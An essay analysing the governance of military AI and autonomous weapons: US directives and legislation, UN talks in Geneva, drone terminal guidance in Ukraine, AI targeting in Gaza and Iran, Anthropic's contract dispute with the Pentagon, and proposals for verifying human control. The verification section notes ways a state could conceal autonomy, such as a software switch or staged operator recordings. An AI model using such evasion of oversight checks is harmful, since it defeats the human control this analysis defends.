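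The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. This is sensible, since an army under attack cannot always wait for six signatures, but it means the review can be skipped when restraint is being tested. Similarly, the order not to use Patriot's automatic mode was abandoned when Scuds arrived in 1991.

Congress has responded with reporting requirements in three defence acts. The first required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive. The next year's act required it to list its approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons annually, and the act for 2026 required it to report each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and include the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress how long a waiver has actually lasted if it extends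 the waiver or never set an end date.

A directive is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that so that it keeps up with AI. The order could produce a stricter or a looser directive, though Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 suggests a looser one. He described competitive pressure unusually plainly for an official document, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its makers intend).

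Writing the rules into law would make them harder to drop. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence act for 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which a few members of both parties had sought since 2023. For other weapons, it would put the directive's review process into law. It would also require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. A central register would collect failures and near misses. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, the rules on testing and human oversight would apply even before prototyping.

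The draft would require a human to approve any nuclear launch ("in the loop") and to supervise most other weapons, with the ability to stop them ("on the loop"). The supervision requirement would be strict for some of those other weapons. Read literally, it might rule out drones that keep attacking after the enemy has jammed their link, since nobody can stop them.

The committee, however, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies rather than slow down. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists permission for a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems among the draft's achievements. The Pentagon has gone ahead with its own plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set the plan's timetable in December. The draft would also give new testing duties to an office whose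 budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The nuclear clause covers only the decision to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill eight days earlier that would have barred AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that restriction out. If the draft became law, an AI system could still prepare the list of targets from which the president chose. Restricting that would be a much greater sacrifice, because planners have a use for AI in targeting, whereas hardly anyone in Washington is asking for AI to order a launch.

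In July 2026 the act had not passed, and the House and Senate drafts still differed. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures that identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of autonomous force. The Senate draft is far more detailed but does not mention the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the rules aside. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write parts of the directive into law while keeping some power to waive them. They also suggest an expiry date after a year or two, so that Congress has to review the rules before they become obsolete, but the rules could then lapse without a replacement, as New START did.

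### Declarations and summits

Political declarations fall between national rules and treaties, because governments endorse them without binding themselves in law. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agreed to conduct legal reviews, test systems carefully, train operators, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

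The declaration that American officials presented in February 2023 included the 2022 pledge to keep humans in control of informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the version that other states endorsed that November omitted it. Removing the pledge may have made the declaration easier to endorse for governments without nuclear weapons, though Washington also missed a chance to persuade other states to adopt its wording.

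The nuclear pledge reappeared the next year in a document from a series of summits on responsible military AI. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a modest call to action that the United States and China joined. Israel attended but did not join. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The Arms Control Association notes that the blueprint described human control of actions critical to nuclear decisions as "especially crucial", and lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among its supporters. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and China declined.

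The number of great powers in support had fallen from two to one to none in three years. The United States changed its position after a change of president, as it recently did on landmines. China changed earlier, and its decision is harder to explain, since it accepted the narrower nuclear statement with Biden only two months after turning down the wider one in Seoul. This is some evidence that China disliked the words about informing decisions, although the Blueprint covered many other subjects and China may have objected to any of them.

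Declarations of this kind have some value. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal form makes little difference to whether states obey it, and officers and lawyers inside a government can cite a declaration when they object to a weapon. But a government can drop a declaration without notice or a vote in parliament.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main attempt at binding rules has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers and the 1980 rules on landmines. The convention's members had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade when they met for a review conference on 16 November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set that year as the deadline for starting negotiations.

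ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the seven countries that proposed to begin negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Reuters reported around 100 in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130 for and about a dozen against. That count must include countries outside the convention, since only 128 belong to it.

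Those numbers mattered little because the convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Even if each of 128 members independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a text, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one would object. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia held up the opening day in November with a dispute over the rights of observers. Russia kept objecting until early on Saturday morning.

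*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold works with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his verdict on the result is predictable, but the news agencies report the same outcome.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
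| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely restating existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

At one point the text provided for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and included a presumption that it would become a protocol, but the presumption was later removed. Delegates seemed unsure what a framework protocol was. By the end, the members had agreed to keep talking until 2028 about an instrument whose content and legal force they had not settled.

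The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though she admitted one could also see the glass as half empty. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol at least remained possible and that the mandate was short. Both points are fair, since without consensus the conference could have ended with no mandate at all. But two more years of talks will not delay any weapon, and the members will still need consensus in 2028.

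Russia's refusal to negotiate reveals more about its intentions than most of the pledges do. It could have agreed to talks without accepting any particular rule, because it could have vetoed the final text. Yet its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If Russia had expected treaty talks to have no influence, it would have had little reason to hold out over a verb until 3:30 in the morning. It apparently thinks that even an unfinished negotiation can create expectations that are awkward to ignore.

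### The arguments over binding rules

Supporters of a treaty mostly argue that the need for one is urgent and that human judgement is valuable. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states in November 2026 to agree binding rules "before it is too late". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Pope Leo XIV and several humanitarian groups want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

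States banned blinding lasers just before armies had begun to depend on them, which supports the point about timing. It may already be late for a similar ban on autonomous drones, since fighting in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East is providing evidence of what they can do.

Türk proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and weapons whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The first prohibition is closer to the clear limits that states have kept to in the past. The second depends on the word "adequately", and almost any government could claim that it understands its weapons well enough. The first is also difficult to apply, because it would cover weapons that target people in practice as well as by design, and a drone built to attack trucks will usually kill the driver.

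The United States objects to international control as such. When it voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, its delegation warned of "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, when the United Nations recorded only North Korea and Russia as voting against it in committee. Klare connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

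The American objection is hard to defend as a description of the resolution, which mainly set up a three-day exchange of views. It is more reasonable as a prediction, because campaigners do hope that talks will lead to rules. Those rules would constrain an American army that follows them carefully more than a rival that ignores them. A state that thinks it is ahead may also feel that it gives up more by agreeing to a limit.

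Russia's objections are mostly about definitions. In comments to the United Nations, it accepted that human control is an important constraint on AI weapons and agreed that a human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or similar phrases into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear meaning in international law. It also argued that states can exercise control in several ways.

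This argument has some merit because the phrases are vague, and vague rules on bombing and submarines collapsed as soon as war tested them. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" of nuclear decisions and Russia rejects the phrase, though both claim to want people in charge. But governments normally define such terms by negotiating, which Russia refused to do in Geneva.

Israel has said less in public this year. In earlier rounds of the talks it argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that they could make attacks more precise. The United States long made the same two points. The law of war does apply to every weapon, and a machine that never panics might sometimes spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. But existing law does not settle how much a person must know about a particular strike before allowing it, or how long an approval lasts,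 and armies differ on both. Precision also does not help if the machine has the wrong target, as when the RAF Tornado's crew were killed.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the consensus-based talks in Geneva. Landmine campaigners did this in the 1990s, when the Geneva talks produced only weak restrictions, and they had a treaty within about two years. Russia could not veto an agreement on autonomous weapons made in the same way, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join it. A member that bordered Russia would also have the same reason to leave that Finland had for leaving the landmine treaty.

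## What armed forces hand to machines in practice

Most official promises about human control concern who gives the final order. In recent wars, people have usually still given that order, while machines have taken over more of the work before and after it. Some evidence comes from armed forces themselves, but much comes from unnamed officers, manufacturers or their enemies, who all have reasons to exaggerate or conceal.

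### Drones that finish the attack

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine carries a camera and a radio, and a pilot steers it by video until it hits something. Both armies jam the radio link, and the signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees or buildings, so pilots often lose control in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance solves this problem by having the pilot mark a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then keeps that vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers towards it.

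Bondar (2025) reports in a CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would then use fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Even if the real gain is half as large, neither side could easily give it up while the other kept it.

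The pilot still chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the computer takes over. If the computer takes over 500 metres away from a vehicle and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, nobody can recall it for the last 25 seconds, even if the soldiers in the vehicle climb out and surrender. The computer may also lose the vehicle and lock on to something nearby. These are real losses of control, though much smaller than letting the drone look for its own target.

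Drones have reportedly chosen their own targets too. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had, on a small scale, carried out attacks without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims may be true, but Saker had a product to sell and Ukraine had an interest in making Russian weapons look alarming. Investigators can find a powerful processor in a wrecked drone, but they cannot tell from it whether a pilot chose the target. Unlike terminal guidance, regular use of drones that choose their own targets is not well documented.

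Jamming has also pushed both armies towards a technology that keeps people in control. From 2024 Russia, and then Ukraine, fielded large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Jammers cannot disrupt the signal it carries, so the pilot can steer until impact. The fibre is heavy, can snag and limits the drone's range, so it does not replace automated terminal guidance everywhere. Still, these drones show that if engineers find another way to solve the same problem, an army under severe pressure may automate less than it could.

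### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's army has used software in Gaza to suggest what to bomb. The army has publicly described one system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

Most of what outsiders know about a second system, Lavender, comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose account Abraham (2024) reports in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*. They said the software rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000. After a sample check found it was about 90% accurate, the army let officers adopt its lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm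 that the target was a man.

The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, software helps to produce names and a person checks them, but the accounts differ over how much the check was worth. Nobody outside the army can settle this, because it has not published how long officers took or how many names they rejected.

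If the officers are right, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people, an error rate of 10%, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Twenty seconds is too short to find such errors. These officers were at the third level of Bode and Watts's five-level scale, approving targets that a program had chosen, but they had little more time than an air defence crew.

In Gaza, the decision to pursue so many people created much of the time pressure, and Israeli commanders could have reduced it by accepting a shorter list. The targets were mostly not incoming missiles, so the enemy did not force the army to check each one in 20 seconds. Abraham's sources say that the army used this kind of attack only against senior commanders before the war, then extended it to junior fighters. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 37,000 hours at an hour each.

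### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The US military has acknowledged using AI in the war but says people made the final decisions, according to *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (Fox News).

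A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war. The US Army's ambitions are more informative. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If the same 20 people made them all, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

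One of the strikes on Iran hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reports. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

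All of these statements could be true. The software may have worked as intended but used records that were years out of date, and a person may then have approved the result. People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had put the wrong building on the target list, and the databases meant to catch such errors still showed the embassy at its old address.

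AI could have contributed to the deaths at Minab by moving the school up the target list, by making an old record look recently checked, or by producing so many targets that nobody had time to look at a recent image. A slower process would have helped most in the last case. To find out which happened, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. The Pentagon presumably has much of this information, but until it publishes some, Minab is stronger evidence that human approval can fail than that AI caused the failure.

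### The American push for speed

The American government has continued to adopt AI during and since the war. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt it faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The same month he ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

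On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring scattered drone programmes together under one four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent obtained a memo dated 30 November that sets the timetable.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
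| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo adds that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress can therefore delay the headquarters more easily than the work planned for it.

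Many of the command's drones will have human pilots, so its creation does not by itself mean that machines will choose targets. A single headquarters might also test weapons more consistently than several competing programmes. But the command's mission statement is about building cheap unmanned forces at scale and "winning the cost exchange", and it does not mention human judgement. Giving each drone its own pilot is expensive when drones are cheap and numerous, so the command has a reason to let one person supervise many.

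The robotics careers may matter more in the long run than the deadlines. Few officers' careers depended on blinding lasers when states banned them, but by the 2030s the United States could have senior officers whose whole experience is in unmanned warfare, and they would probably resist a limit on it more strongly than today's officers would.

### China's programmes and the worries of its experts

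There is much less evidence about China, because Beijing says little about how its forces use AI. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, fills some of the gaps using technical journals, industry reports and the press. It links AI to the guidance of the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, to early-warning radars and bombers, and to uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. These sources show what Chinese engineers are working on, but they are less reliable on whether the systems work, and they seldom reveal what an operator must approve.

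The DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. This complicates promises that treat the two kinds of weapon differently. American policy, for example, requires "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" for conventional force. An enemy watching a DF-26 being prepared for launch could not easily tell which kind of decision was being made, or who was making it.

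Saalman also cites a study, prepared for an American military institute, that predicts Chinese nuclear orders will go straight from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the joint command. China is also thought to be building satellites and radars that would give earlier warning of an attack. Software that combined their data could give leaders more time. But with fewer headquarters between the leaders and the missiles, fewer officers could question a false alarm, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980.

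Chinese experts discuss these dangers openly. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence just by making retaliation look doubtful, even if it could not find every Chinese missile. Leaders who feared losing their mobile launchers would feel pressure to fire first. An arms race could also force countries to deploy unsafe AI. The scholar Lu Chuanying worries that in an emergency leaders would not know whether to trust a system whose workings they could not see.

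The same literature also includes more hopeful views. Chen and Zhu thought better reconnaissance could give rivals more credible information about each other, and stronger silos could protect a country's ability to retaliate. A 2022 article from Dalian Maritime University added that AI might make early warning more reliable.

These worries show that some Chinese experts understand the case for restraint, but they do not show that the armed forces accept it. Saalman finds that Chinese researchers write largely in response to American systems and that China is pursuing similar capabilities. An American programme meant to keep ahead of China puts competitive pressure on China by giving its engineers a model to follow and an argument for funding.

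### Anthropic's refusal

Private companies make most of the advanced AI that the Pentagon wants, so a supplier might impose limits that the government would not impose on itself, as Anthropic tried to do. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

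In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

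Amodei refused. On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. If the reports about Maven are right, the military then used a model in the war that its leaders had just called a danger to national security.

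Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare safely, given how much harm a mistake could do. This objection is limited because a more reliable model could remove it. He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

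The Pentagon's argument was about who has authority over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said that Anthropic wanted an approval role in those operations, because its leaders had suggested that commanders could call the company to request an exception to a limit. An officer in the middle of a battle cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Voters also have no power to remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company may turn down military business but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

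Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what the military asks it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Two courts reached opposite results under two different laws.

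| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, without due process or evidence of a sabotage risk | Hegseth acted within his authority when he weighed the risks of a new technology |
| Practical effect | Rejects the government-wide ban and the order to all military contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of defence work |

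The appeals court had already declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's (2026) *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This fear concerns future versions of Claude more than the installed one, so Judge Lin's finding does not fully address it. The Pentagon tests every new version before use, but testers could miss a hidden flaw. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg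 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. In early December the request was apparently still pending, and the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

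Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put its limits back into a military contract. The cases will mainly settle how much a refusal costs. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, a loss that directors of other companies would notice.

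### How much a supplier can hold back

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. On 1 May it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, the Pentagon says that the companies accepted "any lawful use" and that Claude had originally been the only AI model available on classified networks.

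A contract term allowing "any lawful use" lets the government set the limits. American law does not ban autonomous weapons in general, and the main restriction is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can revise or waive. OpenAI's first agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published descriptions are too brief to show what the safety layer would prevent.

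A refusal restrains a government only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of eight companies independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse is only about 17%. Companies do influence one another, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so a joint refusal is possible. But each company also knows that its rivals will gain if it refuses alone, which is the same problem that rival states face on a larger scale.

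Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had ended the same way, with other companies taking over the work. In September 2025 Microsoft also cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data and planned to use another provider. Refusals can still be useful because they can cause delay and force a public argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made public emails, meetings and contract terms that would otherwise have remained secret.

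Johansen and Kruck (2025) explain in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* why such disputes are likely to recur. A government needs private companies' skill, but the more it relies on that skill, the less it controls them, and strict rules may drive the best companies away. They expect governments to impose binding rules backed by penalties when technology is changing quickly and rivalry between states is intense. Hegseth's January order and the action against Anthropic closely fit this expectation. The government also found it hard to do without the company's skill. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its ban, other agencies were reportedly beginning to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

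In this theory, a company that withholds its product from a military use has escaped the state's control. But its refusal may also keep a person in control of a weapon. If elected leaders want to automate, stronger democratic control over suppliers could therefore reduce human control over force. Voters might object, but surveys suggest that they object less when they learn of a rival's progress.

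Anthropic's limit was also narrower than the publicity suggested. It existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce it or to check whether the military obeyed. Under it, Claude could still help build a target list as long as a person approved the attacks. Claude's reported use in Maven on the day 1,000 targets were hit would have been within the terms.

### Erosion with a person still in charge

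In all these cases except the disputed reports of independent drones, officials can say that people remain in charge.

| Case | What machines do | What people still do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | Steer drones in the last stage of attack | Choose the target | Whether some drones choose their own |
| Israel in Gaza | Suggest people and buildings to attack | Approve the targets | How carefully officers checked |
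| United States in Iran | Combine data and help select targets | Make the final decision, according to the military | AI's part in the Minab strike |
| China | Guidance, surveillance and early warning | Keep control of "relevant" weapons, according to the government | Almost everything about how operators use the systems |

Maven's role grew through a series of modest steps, and no official announced that machines would now decide. In 2017 the project used AI to pick out objects in drone video. By February 2024 American forces were using it to find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command responsible for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that people checked every step. She added that the software the command had tried for recommending the order of attack and the best weapon frequently did worse than people. Two years later Maven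 was helping to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

Suppose an officer spends eight hours reviewing targets. The officer can review eight targets at an hour each, 48 at ten minutes each, or 1,440 at 20 seconds each. The officer is in the loop in all three cases, and a commander could move from the first to the last by shortening the review a little every few months. Each change would look more efficient, and an officer who objected would have to explain why such a small reduction mattered.

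Human control was often poor in earlier wars, so the argument that it is eroding can be overstated. British bomber crews in 1940 could barely find the right town, and nobody carefully considered each house they might hit. A good system might show a reviewer a school that a tired analyst would have missed. Faster sorting could also leave more time for difficult decisions, but the best-documented examples so far suggest that commanders have used much of the time saved to attack more targets.

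Erosion is also reversible in principle, because an army could restore a longer review with a single order, without building anything. But it would then strike fewer targets with the same staff, and after several years it might no longer have the analysts to do the work by hand. The 18th Airborne Corps, for example, could not quickly find another 2,000 people to do it.

Gradual change weakens most of the conditions that helped states hold back in the past. Campaigners have no new weapon to oppose. "A person approves every strike" is nearly as simple a rule as "no gas", but an army can follow it even as the approval becomes mostly a formality. Legislators face the same difficulty. The Senate's draft rules would cover weapons that select and attack targets, but a targeting program that gives an officer 20 seconds to agree formally only gives advice.

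Three figures would show whether human review is still working: how long reviewers spend on each target, how often they reject the software's suggestion, and how often they consult evidence the software did not supply. No armed force in these cases publishes any of them. A low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its suggestions, so even an honest government would need to compare its reviewers' decisions with what later proved true. That comparison is possible for Minab, but the Pentagon has not released the results.

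## Whether human control can be verified

A government that published its review times and rejection rates would still have to convince a rival that the numbers were true. Missile limits were easier to check because satellites could count silos, and the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors also made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that such checks rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that no equivalent exists for AI.

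Human control consists of software that waits for an order and a procedure that requires a person to give one, so a drone that needs approval can look exactly like one that does not. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note that removing the need for approval could be as simple as throwing a software switch. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for data centres to become verifiable in that time.

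### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, who want a ban on autonomous weapons, propose checking each attack afterwards instead of checking the weapon in advance. The console would record what the operator saw, their hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. A computer would then calculate a hash of the recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.

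A "glass box", so called because both sides would know its design, would store the code and the time of the order. A second box on the drone would record when the weapon fired. The state would keep its recordings, and inspectors would collect only the codes. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that some months later inspectors request recordings, either at random or because an attack looked suspicious, and check that they still match the codes.

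This method would show that an order came before the shot, and it would reveal almost nothing to the enemy while the fighting continued, but the recordings would eventually expose some tactics and show how well the drone's sensors work. Harack and colleagues suggest that software could check the recordings without letting foreign inspectors watch them, but they expect it to be very difficult to turn legal rules into tests a computer can apply.

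A hash proves that nobody has changed a recording since the computer sealed it, but the recording may have been false from the start. A state could film someone pressing a button while a computer gave the real order, or it could fly drones without recording boxes. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command.

Sealed records might also reveal that approval has become a formality, for example if an officer spent 20 seconds on each target. But in Altmann's version the recording starts immediately before the operator selects a target, so a treaty would have to require an earlier start to show how much thought went into the selection.

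### Looking inside the weapon

Inspectors who read a weapon's software would learn its weaknesses, and the owner could install a different version as soon as they left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a device that alerts inspectors whenever the software changes. They add that a routine update just before a war could then look like preparation to cheat.

Hardware is harder to change than software. Harack and colleagues describe how a state could show that a drone's onboard computer has no connection to its trigger, so that only a signal from outside the drone can fire the weapon. An automated system elsewhere could send that signal, but the enemy could jam it, so requiring an outside signal would still restrict the weapon.

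A state could also show that a drone's chip is too weak for full autonomy, but this limit would weaken as software improved. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a chip with a sixteenth of the necessary power would be powerful enough in three years. Both kinds of inspection would also reveal design details that could help an enemy defeat the weapon.

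A more ambitious method would let both states watch a technician load an approved AI model onto the drone. The drone would encrypt the model with its own key, and inspectors could later check the model's digital fingerprint, perhaps even in wreckage. Harack and colleagues know of nobody who has built the necessary hardware, and think it might take several years of focused work. One version would lock the model in permanently. An army whose enemy changes tactics every month would be unlikely to accept this version, because it could not update the model.

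Some governments cannot verify human control even over their own weapons. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) finds that African states buying AI-enabled weapons rely on the suppliers' claims about how the weapons identify targets and when they hold fire. Such a state could promise human control in good faith but be wrong about how its weapons work.

### Checks that leave the software alone

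A limit on size, range or payload is much easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and measure fuel tanks without learning how the weapon's software works. A state could still evade it by arming civilian drones, and the limit would also cover drones that people steer. Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles but considers it too late, since about 40 countries already have armed drones.

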